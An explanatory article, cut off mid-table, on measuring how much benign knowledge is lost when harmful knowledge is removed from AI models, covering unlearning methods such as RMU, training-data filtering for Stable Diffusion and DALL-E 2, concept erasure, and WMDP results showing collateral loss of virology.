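# Measuring how far harmful and benign knowledge are entangled before removing either

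## What is removed, what should stay, and what entanglement means

Knowledge removal means building or altering an AI model so that it cannot use certain information, usually because that information could help someone do harm. Typical targets are the parts of virology relevant to weapons, methods of breaking into computers, and explicit images. Each of these is closely related to harmless subjects. Before removing virology from a language model, a developer will want to know what knowledge of medicine and general biology the model will lose with it.

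Published results differ on how much benign knowledge is lost when harmful knowledge is removed. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on protein sequences with every viral protein left out, and performance on non-viral proteins hardly changed. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) removed hazardous biology knowledge from a chat model that was already trained. The model retained college biology but also lost introductory virology, which they consider a flaw in the method. A developer would like to know which outcome to expect before filtering training data or removing knowledge from a trained model.

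### How a model learns

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given the beginning of a text, it outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). During training, a program feeds it real text and penalises each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The average penalty is the loss. The program then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, and moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Many image generators learn the same way, except that the program adds noise to a picture, the model estimates the noise, and the loss measures the error of the estimate.

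The model processes an input in layers, and each layer turns the input into a long list of numbers called a representation, or the layer's activations. Representations change with each input, while parameters stay fixed once training ends. Inputs that the model treats as similar tend to have representations that are close together.

Perplexity is the loss put on a more readable scale, by taking its exponential. If a model gives each correct token in a medical text a probability of 1/4, its loss is ln 4, or about 1.39, and its perplexity is 4, the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Suppose that removing virology lowers that probability to 1/8. Perplexity on the medical text rises to 8, and the perplexity ratio, after divided by before, is 2. Suppose also that perplexity on virology text rises from 4 to 64, a ratio of 16. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*,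 combine two such figures into a collateral damage ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{\log(\text{perplexity ratio on the evaluation set})}{\log(\text{perplexity ratio on the forget set})} = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln 16} = 0.25$$

A value of 0 means that the removal did not damage the neighbour, and 1 means that it damaged the neighbour as much as the target. Dividing by the damage to the target matters because a removal that barely affects its target will barely affect anything else. For the same reason, researchers often draw a trade-off curve, which shows the lowest damage to retained knowledge at each level of forgetting, and compare methods or models at the same level.

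Perplexity is only a proxy for what a user would notice. In one setting Su and colleagues tested, perplexity on text from the same domain as the forgotten material rose about 3.5-fold, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions about that text fell only from 57.9% to 54.3%.

### Forget, adjacent and retain domains

The forget domain is the knowledge that a developer does not want the model to have. The retain domain is everything the model should keep, and the adjacent domain is the part of it closest in subject to the forget domain, as general biology is to virology. Nobody can write out a whole domain, so developers use samples of data, called the forget set and the retain set. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) divides English Wikipedia this way. Biology articles, about 3.7% of the training tokens, form the forget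 domain. Articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment form the adjacent domain, and all other articles, from history to the sciences unrelated to biology, make up the rest of the retain domain.

The choice of what to remove determines part of the damage before any removal begins. Li and colleagues sort biology into three categories: general facts to preserve, expert topics to remove, such as reverse genetics (techniques for reconstructing viruses), and recipes for weapons. They hope that removing the expert topics will put the recipes out of reach. They therefore deliberately target knowledge that leads to the real hazard or is closely related to it, including some that working virologists need. Maiwald and colleagues define six nested forget domains, ranging from influenza A proteins alone to all viral proteins and their close relatives from other organisms. The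 widest domain therefore includes some non-viral biology by design.

The standard for clean removal is the reference model, which is trained from scratch without the forget data. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2024) defines this formally. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the training procedure, $D$ the training data and $S$ the forget set. Ideal removal yields models with the same distribution as $\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S)$. The definition compares distributions because training runs with different random starting points end with different parameters.

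A reference model also helps to separate two causes of damage to medical knowledge. If the reference model is worse at medicine, that is because the virology texts left out of its training also taught medicine. Any damage beyond that comes from the removal procedure acting on a model whose parts serve several subjects. Wybitul and colleagues use the same standard to decide when to end a run. They stop once the loss on biology exceeds that of a model trained without biology by a small margin, because they take any further rise to reflect a broken model rather than more forgetting. The drawback is that a reference model takes a full training run.

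### Three routes of removal

Data filtering deletes forget-domain material before training begins. The pipeline in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) passes documents through rules and then through a machine-learning classifier. The developers tuned the classifier on expert-labelled examples of biothreat-related text and ordinary biology so that it would flag fewer harmless documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier caught 98% of the hazardous documents at a precision of 44%, so more than half of what it flagged was harmless. The filter discarded over 8% of the training data.

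Confinement lets the model learn the subject, but only in parameters that the developer can later delete. Selective Gradient Masking, proposed by Shilov and colleagues, reserves a small share of each layer's components for the forget domain. When the model trains on a forget document, the program computes all gradients and then sets them to zero outside that share, so the document changes only the reserved parameters. On part of the retain data, the program switches the share off, which trains the rest of the network to work without it. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks ("experts"). Its method moves hazardous knowledge into designated experts while the attention layers and other shared parts stay frozen.

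Unlearning starts from a model that already has the knowledge. Its simplest form is gradient ascent, which is ordinary training run backwards: the program moves the parameters in the direction that raises the loss on the forget set. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, note that the reversed gradient also disrupts knowledge with no connection to the target. The loss has no upper limit, so the objective itself contains no point at which to stop. Practitioners therefore add a counterweight and minimise

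$$\text{loss on the retain set} - \lambda \times \text{loss on the forget set},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how hard to push.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced, works on the representations inside the model instead of on its predictions. The program draws one random direction $u$ and keeps it fixed. For each token $t$, let $h(t)$ be the activations at a chosen layer of the model under training, and $h_0(t)$ the activations at that layer in a frozen copy of the original. RMU minimises

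$$\underbrace{\lVert h(t) - c\,u \rVert^2}_{\text{averaged over forget text}} + \;\alpha\, \underbrace{\lVert h(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2}_{\text{averaged over retain text}}$$

The forget term pushes activations on hazardous text towards a single large, meaningless vector that later layers can barely use. The coefficient $c$ sets the vector's size. The retain term, weighted by $\alpha$, keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values. Training updates only the weights in the chosen layer and the two before it.

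The retain term protects only the kinds of text that the retain set contains. Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia text because training on a retain set close in subject to the forget set tended to restore the unwanted knowledge. They note that general text gives RMU no way to determine exactly which biology to keep. The loss of introductory virology fits that explanation, in which case it would be due as much to the choice of retain set as to anything about virology.

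### Three senses of entanglement

Researchers use the word "entanglement" for three things. One is entanglement in the subject matter, where the same fact serves both harmful and harmless purposes. Knowing how a virus enters cells, for example, helps people design vaccines and weapons. This kind of entanglement would exist even without neural networks. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) points out that some proponents of unlearning assume a dual-use topic such as synthetic biology is a workable target.

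Entanglement in the model is the degree to which two domains share structure inside a network, such as the representations, processing pathways and parameters that Wybitul and colleagues list. Two models trained on the same text can differ in how entangled the domains are. Zhao and colleagues suggest that unlearning could cause damage when an example in the forget set has nearly the same representation as one in the retain set. A method that forces the model to mislabel the first will probably make it mislabel the second too. Their Entanglement Score, also called the Variance Entanglement Score, compares the spread within the two sets with the distance between them.

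Entanglement in the outcome is the damage observed after removal. *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark in which models must forget facts about invented authors, uses "knowledge entanglement" this way, to mean a model's tendency to forget other things along with the target. In one experiment, answers about the other invented authors deteriorated sharply as forgetting went on, while answers about real authors deteriorated less.

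Keeping the senses of entanglement separate matters for prediction, because if entanglement means observed damage, then "entanglement causes damage" is true by definition and can't be used to predict anything. The literature does not always separate them. In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) use one name for both correlated internal features and similarity of meaning.

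The effect of overlap in the model also depends on the removal method. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) scored how strongly each fact in a forget set connects to the others. Before unlearning, models recalled well-connected facts more easily, with average correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After gradient ascent combined with a penalty for drifting from the original model, the correlation fell to between −0.14 and −0.25, so better-connected facts tended to be less likely to survive. Under a different unlearning method, the correlation weakened but stayed positive. The paper attributes the reversal to connected facts sharing parameters, which gradient ascent changes again with every related fact. These correlations are modest and concern only facts inside the forget domain.

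### Why networks share structure

Harmful and benign knowledge become entangled partly because building the same machinery twice would use up parameters for no gain. Training favors any change that lowers the loss, and machinery for grammar, reading tables or protein chemistry lowers it on both virology and medicine.

A less obvious reason is superposition. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of networks, think of a network as storing features (properties of the input, such as "is written in French") as directions in its activation space. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can use this extra room to store more features than they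 have dimensions. They trained a model to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were usually all present, the model stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a regular pentagon.

When features share dimensions, a reading of one can also pick up part of another, an error researchers call interference. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calculates this error for the pentagon, where neighbouring directions are 72° apart. When two neighbouring features are active at full strength, a reading along the first returns 1 + cos 72°, or about 1.31, instead of 1. The network can tolerate the error as long as few features are active at once.

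Deleting a feature permanently removes part of any other feature that overlaps with it. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives the rule for the simplest kind of deletion, which flattens the space along one feature's direction. A second feature whose direction has cosine $r$ with the first keeps a fraction $1 - r^2$ of its squared length. Deleting one corner of the pentagon therefore removes about 10% of the squared length of each of the two adjacent features and about 65% of each of the two opposite ones. When two features point in exactly opposite directions, deleting one deletes the other. In 30 small models built that way, the deletion raised the average error on the feature that was meant to stay from 0.020 to 0.046.

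It is uncertain how far this carries over to large models. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what to generalise from their toy models. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that the features of a trained network are usually unknown, so researchers have to estimate them, and the estimates have documented failures. Nobody can yet list every feature that shares a direction with virology.

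Superposition suggests that removing knowledge of one subject can damage knowledge of others. Interference hurts only when two features are active together, so the features that can overlap with the least harm are those rarely active at the same time, and these may be unrelated. Su and colleagues found that plain gradient ascent on one model raised average perplexity 5.2-fold on the forget set, 3.8-fold on other text from the same domain and 2.4-fold on unrelated domains. However, gradient ascent is crude enough to cause the damage in unrelated domains even without superposition.

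### What an advance measure must do

A useful measure has to be available before the removal and take a fraction of the resources. Trying out every candidate takes a lot of them. Su and colleagues tested 100 forget sets, and the altered models for a single pairing of model and method filled about 1.5 terabytes. The removal method also limits what a developer can measure. A developer who plans to unlearn can examine the trained model, but one who plans to filter doesn't have one yet and must work from the text or a smaller trial model.

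The measure should also either rank the candidate forget sets or estimate how much damage removing each one would do. Su and colleagues aim for a ranking, which is enough to decide which forget sets to inspect first and where to use extra retain data. But a developer deciding whether to remove virology at all needs to know roughly how many medical questions the model will start to get wrong.

An entanglement measure should also identify which neighbouring knowledge will be damaged, because averages hide this. When Li and colleagues applied RMU, accuracy on a broad academic test fell by about one percentage point, but accuracy on virology, one of the test's subjects, collapsed. A developer can act on a forecast at that level of detail. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that unlearning did the most damage to retained examples whose representations lay closest to the forget set, and it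 proposes sampling those examples more often during unlearning to protect them.

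## Filtering explicit images and the drawing of human bodies

The best-known example of collateral damage from data filtering is Stable Diffusion 2.0, an image generator that Stability AI released in November 2022 after removing explicit images from its training data. According to Fortune (2022), the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that a model able to draw both children and pornography was too dangerous, so one of the two had to be removed. Users then found that the new model was worse than its predecessor at drawing people of any kind.

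Stability AI largely agreed, writing in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset" and that users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. It said that pictures of buildings, wildlife and landscapes had improved. Because the filter had been deleting harmless pictures, the developers loosened it for version 2.1 and trained the 2.0 model further on the larger selection. They reported better anatomy and hands but gave no measurements.

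The complaint returned in June 2024 with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* (2024) reported that the model kept turning people into monsters, and 404 Media found the Stable Diffusion forum on Reddit full of images of mangled hands and upside-down bodies. Many users blamed the removal of adult images. Stability AI said in its *License Update* that the model had trouble mainly with body poses and words that were too rare in the training set, but did not say why they were rare. A filter could have made them rare, but so could a collection of web images with few captioned pictures of people lying down.

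Stable Diffusion 3.5, released in October 2024, could draw the pose that had made its predecessor notorious, according to PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Can Generate Pictures of Women Lying Down on Grass* (2024). Stability AI admitted that the earlier release had fallen short of its standards, but the report gives no cause for the improvement.

### How a strict threshold removes harmless pictures

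To filter explicit images, developers use a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples, to score each image from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be explicit. They then delete every image that scores above a threshold. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, the developers set the threshold at 0.1, according to its model card on Hugging Face, and used a classifier from LAION, the organisation that assembled the images. They also dropped images that scored below 4.5 on a separate scale of visual appeal. For version 2.1, they raised the threshold for explicit content to 0.98.

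If the scores were accurate probabilities, one in ten images scoring 0.1 would be explicit, so a filter with a threshold of 0.1 would delete nine harmless images with that score for every explicit one. With a threshold of 0.98, it would delete forty-nine explicit images with that score for every harmless one. Real scores are less accurate, but a lower threshold always deletes more harmless images.

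The harmless images that a strict filter deletes are also a biased sample. LAION's classifier works on representations from CLIP, a network that places images and captions with similar content close together. Swimwear, painted nudes, medical photographs and people lying in bed share bare skin and poses with explicit images, so they tend to get intermediate scores. A landscape scores near zero, so the filter keeps it at any threshold. A strict filter therefore removes much of the adjacent domain as well as the forget domain.

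Stability AI's post gives no figure for how many images the 2.0 filter deleted. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), a study of fast image generators, used LAION's scores with a threshold of 0.2 and kept over 90% of LAION-Pop. LAION-Pop is a filtered subset of LAION's main dataset, so the share could be quite different in other datasets. OpenAI removed about 5% of the training data for DALL-E 2, its 2022 image generator, and found that most of the removed images did not violate its content policy.

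The choice of classifier can matter as much as the threshold. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, ran four safety classifiers over the same 7.94 million computer-generated images. Three flagged between 1.2% and 2.4%, and the fourth flagged 12.8%. On 1.5 million real photographs, the four rates were closer together, ranging from 0.9% to 3.4%.

A filter that catches more of the unwanted images can also discard many more harmless ones. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested more than 20 ways of detecting pictures of children so that developers could remove them from training data. On a labelled sample of images containing people, one model that answers questions about images found 87.9% of the pictures of children and wrongly flagged 10.9% of the rest. Letting it read the captions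 and adding a long list of keywords raised detection to 93.9% and false alarms to 35.0%. Some of the false alarms occur because keywords match parts of longer words, as when a search for "brat" finds "celebration".

Creţu and colleagues applied the stronger method to a dataset of 2.3 million images, and it deleted 27.2% of them. They estimate that 41.9% of the dataset shows people and that 16.9% of the images with people show a child, so about 7% of the dataset shows a child. Roughly three quarters of the deleted images were therefore harmless even by the definition the filter used.

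### Whether the filter caused the malformed bodies

Comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with version 1 cannot settle whether filtering explicit images changed how the model draws people. Stability AI also replaced the text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers for the image model, and changed the training data in other ways. Any of these changes could affect how the model draws people.

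The step from 2.0 to 2.1 is closer to a fair comparison. According to the version notes on Hugging Face, the developers trained the 2.0 base model for 220,000 more steps on the same dataset, with the threshold raised from 0.1 to 0.98. The text encoder stayed the same. But the extra training alone might have improved anatomy. Training a copy of 2.0 for the same 220,000 steps at the old threshold would have controlled for this. The higher-resolution 2.1 model was trained for 55,000 extra steps at 0.1 and then another 155,000 at 0.98. Scoring its drawings of people before and after the switch would have at least partly shown whether the threshold mattered.

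A controlled experiment would train two models from the same random starting point, with the same text encoder, captions, image order and number of steps, and filter the data for only one of them. Researchers would then score anatomy directly, for instance by having people count limbs and fingers in a range of ordinary poses. A control model trained with an equal number of images removed at random would show how much of the damage came from having less data. Another, trained on data filtered by hand, would show how much came from the classifier's mistakes.

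Friedrich and colleagues ran the central comparison, though without scoring anatomy. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on sets of images that differed in size and in the share of unsafe images, from 0% to 9.6%. At the full size of about 8 million images, they compared a model trained on the original data, 1.2% of it unsafe, with one trained after deleting every flagged image. They found no measurable loss of quality:

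| Measure | Original data | Flagged images deleted |
|---|---|---|
| FID (distance from real photographs; lower is better) | 27.9 | 28.1 |
| CLIPScore (match between image and prompt; higher is better) | 0.260 | 0.261 |
| ImageReward (predicted human preference; higher is better) | −1.191 | −1.226 |

The small drop in ImageReward does not fit a trend, because the full-size model with the most unsafe images scored −1.214.

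This is good evidence that a precise filter does little damage to a model, but it is weaker evidence about Stable Diffusion 2.0. Nudity and sexual content made up about 42% of the deleted images, or only 0.5% of the training set. The training images were also synthetic, many made by image generators that draw anatomy better than Stable Diffusion 2.0 does. All three measures average over thousands of varied captions, so a model that failed only on people lying down could still score well.

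The experiment also shows how much the ability to draw nudity depends on ordinary pictures. On a set of prompts that mostly asked for unsafe images, the model trained without any flagged images still produced nudity 2.7% of the time, compared with 4.5% for the model trained on the original data. Friedrich and colleagues then deleted every image flagged by any of the four classifiers, a further 14.7% of the data. The share of outputs that were unsafe in any way fell only from 16.6% to 13.6%. They attribute much of the remaining unsafe output to the model's ability to combine harmless images into unsafe ones.

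Training a filtered model to draw harmless subjects better can restore some of what the filter removed. When Friedrich and colleagues trained the filtered model further on about 3,000 safe, attractive pictures, unsafe outputs rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. They suggest this may be because the model had become more capable and realistic in general. If so, some of the overlap is inherent in the subject, and a better classifier would not remove it.

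Creţu and colleagues tested a much more aggressive filter by training pairs of models, one on the full data and one after removing pictures of children. The models in each pair had the same settings, starting weights, image order and noise. The filtered models had more difficulty drawing playgrounds, and more difficulty producing young women for the prompts "woman" and "mother". These losses may have different causes. Photographs of playgrounds usually include children, so even a perfect filter would delete many of them. Young women may disappear because the classifier mistakes them for children, in which case a more accurate classifier could keep them.

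The filter probably made Stable Diffusion 2.0 worse at drawing people. Its developers found that the filter had removed many images of people from the data, and the matched models show that such a loss can make a model worse at drawing related subjects. The evidence is much weaker for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, because the company reported that some poses were rare but did not connect this to a filter.

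### How OpenAI measured and corrected the damage

OpenAI studied the side effects of its filter before releasing DALL-E 2. It trained two copies of an earlier image generator, GLIDE, with identical settings, one on the original data and one on the same data with violent and sexual images filtered out. The filtered model produced less explicit content, but when asked for "a ceo", it drew men almost exclusively. The unfiltered model also drew more men than women, but by a smaller margin.

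OpenAI suspected that the original images showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifier might be biased. To check, its researchers counted selected words in the captions before and after filtering. The frequency of "woman" fell by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. The count covered hundreds of millions of captions and took a few minutes.

A developer can make such a count before training anything, so it takes less computing than most other advance measures. It shows which subjects a filter thins out, but not how much a model will change. Going by the two percentages, the ratio of "woman" to "man" in the captions fell by only about 9%, yet the pictures of chief executives became almost entirely male. Counts of single words also miss combinations. For example, the filter might delete most pictures of women lying down and hardly change the total for "woman".

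To correct the imbalance, OpenAI gave some of the remaining images more weight in training. In its example, a dataset starts with equal numbers of cat and dog photographs. If a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs, two-thirds of the remaining photographs are of cats. Doubling the training loss on each dog photograph restores the balance, just as showing each one twice would.

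Real images do not come in such neat groups, so OpenAI trained a second classifier to guess whether an image $x$ had been drawn from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. Each surviving image then received the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}.$$

If the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that an image came from the unfiltered data, that image's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Images that resemble the deleted ones get large weights, which helps compensate for the deletions.

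OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier simple. A perfect one would learn exactly which images the filter deletes. Filtering raises every surviving image's share of the dataset by the same factor, so they would all get the same weight and the correction would do nothing. A weaker classifier recognises only broad categories, such as pictures of women, so the correction raises the weight of the whole category.

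With the weights applied, the 14% and 6% drops in the caption counts became a 1% drop and a 1% increase. OpenAI also trained the filtered GLIDE model further with the new weights, and its output on the biased examples found earlier came much closer to the unfiltered model's. Reweighting can make pictures of women as frequent as before, but it can only repeat images that survived the filter, so it can do little for a certain pose if the filter has deleted nearly every picture of it.

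OpenAI had set its thresholds to catch nearly all the unwanted images, because adding knowledge to a model later is easier than removing it. A year later, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI relaxed the broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation. This left more training data and reduced the bias against images of women. An early version of the model could still produce nudity or sexual content, so OpenAI also refused some prompts and checked finished images.

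*Haste Makes Waste?* notes that developers of newer models usually disclose little about their training data, so the models' outputs have to serve as indirect evidence. Friedrich and colleagues tested 17 open models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of unsafe outputs rose by about six percentage points a year, but the rate of nudity stayed flat. They consider this consistent with developers filtering sexual images while leaving other unsafe categories mostly unfiltered.

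### Deleting a concept from a trained image model

Developers can also remove a subject after training. For image generators, researchers call this concept erasure. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, describe the usual method. Let $\epsilon_\theta(c)$ be the original model's estimate of the noise in a picture, given the prompt $c$, and $\epsilon_{\theta'}(c)$ the altered model's. The program minimises

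$$\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e) - \epsilon_\theta(c_t) \rVert^2 + \lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_n) - \epsilon_\theta(c_n) \rVert^2,$$

where $c_e$ is the concept to erase, $c_t$ is the prompt that takes its place and $c_n$ is a neutral prompt. Often $c_t$ is simply an empty prompt. The left-hand term makes the model respond to "English springer", a breed of dog, as if the user had typed nothing. The other term keeps the response to the neutral prompt unchanged, but it does not directly protect any other dog.

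To measure the damage, Bui and colleagues chose 25 concepts, five each from dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. They erased one concept at a time and generated 500 images of every concept. An image counted as a success if the right concept was among a standard image classifier's top five predictions, and the damage was the drop in the success rate.

Erasing "English springer" reduced the success rate for drawing that breed to zero and sharply reduced the rates for the four other dog breeds. Most other concepts hardly changed, but two unrelated ones got worse, the oboe and the bell cote (a small structure that holds church bells). The original model had drawn these two recognisably only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for most others, and they got worse whichever concept was erased. The same thing happened to the bell cote and the projector in Stable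 Diffusion 2.1.

Closeness therefore predicted much of the damage, but not all of it. Bui and colleagues describe a "concept space" whose links are the measured damage, so closeness in that space cannot predict the damage. Their concept groups can, because they chose the groups before erasing anything and the damage fell mainly within them. But erasing one concept could harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first. An ordinary distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain this asymmetry. Distance also doesn't identify the concepts that suffer because the model was already poor at drawing them, though a developer can find those in advance by testing the original model.

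Closeness can also cut across categories. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that erasing "red car" affected pictures of a red bus, while erasing "car" failed to remove "red car". A list of neighbours limited to other cars would leave out the affected bus. Researchers have studied whether distances between the words themselves predict these effects better, but mostly in language models.

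Bui and colleagues also erased "nudity", which noticeably degraded only the two weak concepts among the 25 tested. This is reassuring for objects such as trucks and trombones, but none of the 25 concepts was a person, so the experiment could not detect damage to hands or poses, which users had complained about in Stable Diffusion.

The damage also depended on the replacement prompt. For each group, Bui and colleagues erased the same concept with seven different replacements. A synonym did the least harm to other concepts but barely erased the target. Unrelated concepts did about as much harm as an empty prompt. Closely related concepts worked best, such as replacing "English springer" with "Clumber spaniel", another dog breed. Since the model and the erased concept were the same each time, the difference in damage came from the method.

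Bui and colleagues' method, Adaptive Guided Erasure, chooses the replacement automatically. During training, it repeatedly searches for a prompt, or a blend of several, whose images are changing most but still differ from those of the erased concept. It uses that prompt as the replacement and also trains the model to keep drawing it as before. They report that the method preserves harmless concepts almost perfectly. The search finds vulnerable neighbouring concepts without a handmade list, but only after erasure has begun.

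## Unlearning hazardous biology and the loss of ordinary biology

The most widely used test of whether a language model has lost dangerous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (Li et al., 2024). It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Publishing questions about actual weapons would have been dangerous, so the experts who wrote the test asked about closely related knowledge, such as what an attacker would have to learn first. A model that scores badly probably can't help much with an attack, but one that scores well may also be unable to, because it would still have to combine the facts into a plan.

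Li and colleagues then tried to remove the biology and cybersecurity knowledge from three open chat models with RMU, their method of scrambling a model's activations on hazardous text. The biology forget set consisted of research papers, including those the experts had used to write the questions, and the cybersecurity one came from the code-sharing site GitHub. They did not train on the questions themselves. They tested what the models had kept with MMLU, an exam of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Each cell below gives accuracy in per cent before and after RMU. Random guessing scores 25%.

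| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| WMDP chemistry (not targeted) | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 54.7 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
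| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |

The abstract of the WMDP paper states that RMU maintains "general capabilities in areas such as biology and computer science". This fits the college biology scores, where Zephyr and Yi each lost seven correct answers out of 144 and Mixtral lost two. It does not fit the virology scores, where Zephyr and Yi fell to about chance. The body of the paper, unlike the abstract, acknowledges that RMU "unlearns too much".

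Because guessing already earns 25%, the raw scores understate the damage. A better figure is the share of above-chance accuracy that a model lost:

$$\text{share lost} = \frac{\text{before} - \text{after}}{\text{before} - 25}$$

Zephyr lost 84% of its above-chance accuracy on the hazardous biology questions and 97% on ordinary virology. Yi lost 89% on the hazardous questions and all of it on virology. In these two of the three models, RMU removed more of the introductory virology than of the knowledge it targeted. Mixtral lost less on virology (63%) than on the hazardous questions (82%). Zephyr's loss in college biology was 11%.

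Unlearning may have suppressed some of the lost knowledge rather than deleted it. Li and colleagues changed only three layers of each model and concede that RMU may hide knowledge more than remove it. When they trained an unlearned model further on the cybersecurity forget set, its WMDP cybersecurity score recovered. However, simple classifiers trained on the activations of unlearned models recovered the answers only slightly better than chance. The lost virology might also return with further training, but a user who asks the unlearned model about viruses will get bad answers whether that knowledge was suppressed or deleted.

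### How the damage depends on the method

Li and colleagues also tried three older unlearning methods on Zephyr, and all three produced a different pattern of damage. LLMU, which is based on gradient ascent, lowered the hazardous biology score by only 4.2 points and the overall MMLU score by 13.4, so it harmed general knowledge more than its target. SCRUB trains the model's outputs to diverge from the original model's on the forget set and match them elsewhere. It lowered the scores by 19.9 points in hazardous biology, 12.1 in virology and 14.6 in college biology. College biology fell slightly more than virology even though it is further from the target. SSD, which weakens the parameters that matter most for the forget set, lowered the score on the chemistry questions by 12 points, although chemistry was not a target for removal.

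Those chemistry questions are a useful control because they concern hazards in a science that the forget set did not cover. RMU barely changed the scores of two models on them and lowered Yi's by 3.2 points. It did severe damage on subjects close to the target and slight damage on those further away, whereas the older methods did moderate or severe damage everywhere. The subject matter was the same for all four methods, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

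Entanglement may still explain much of the loss in virology. The WMDP biology questions include 228 on dual-use virology and 228 on viral vectors, which are modified viruses that carry genes into cells, so much of the forget set probably dealt with viruses. A reference model trained without the papers in the forget set would show how much introductory virology depends on them, but Li and colleagues did not train one.

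### Why chemistry was left alone

WMDP measures knowledge of hazardous chemistry, but Li and colleagues did not try to remove that knowledge. They were unsure whether the reduction in risk would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities, and they gave no estimate of that damage.

Harmful and benign chemistry could be highly entangled because they share subject matter, which a developer can see by reading the questions. Of the 408 questions on chemistry, 127 fall under general knowledge, the largest category, which covers the basic properties of materials. The paper's account of how someone would use a chemical weapon mentions vapour pressure, solubility and density, which any chemistry student also has to learn.

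Li and colleagues consider most cybersecurity knowledge useful to attackers and defenders alike. They think some biological knowledge, such as the history of weapons programmes, is mainly useful for attack, and that developers could remove it with little loss. They therefore expect unlearning to be more useful for biology than for cybersecurity.

The exam scores do not follow that order. In all three models, computer security lost a smaller share of its above-chance accuracy than virology did. In Zephyr, for example, computer security lost 50% and virology lost 97%. This does not refute their view, because the two exam subjects may not be equally close to their forget sets. MMLU's computer security questions could be mostly about topics the GitHub passages did not cover. Still, an expert's general impression of how dual-use a field is may be a poor guide to which exam scores will fall.

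To remedy the loss, they propose giving the public the unlearned model and giving approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, access to the original. A company that serves its model over the internet can do this if it can verify who its customers are. This approach does not help when a developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download.

### What an overall score hides

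Only 166 of the roughly 14,000 MMLU questions are about virology, so even a large drop in virology accuracy barely changes the overall score. Zephyr answered 87 of the virology questions correctly before RMU and 43 afterwards, and the 44 lost answers are 0.3% of the exam. Getting every virology question wrong would have lowered the overall score by only 0.6 points.

The overall score can still detect a method that breaks the whole model, as LLMU did. Conversation tests have the same weakness. On MT-Bench, which has GPT-4 grade a model's replies, Zephyr's score fell from 7.33 to 7.10.

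A smaller experiment in the WMDP paper shows the problem more cleanly. Li and colleagues used RMU, with textbooks as the forget sets, to remove law, economics or physics from Zephyr. For each subject, they named a closely related one that the model should keep.

| Subject removed | Accuracy on that subject | Accuracy on the related subject | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 56.7 → 27.8 | Jurisprudence: 71.3 → 37.0 | 58.6 → 54.5 |
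| Economics | 60.2 → 27.3 | Econometrics: 45.6 → 41.2 | 58.6 → 55.0 |
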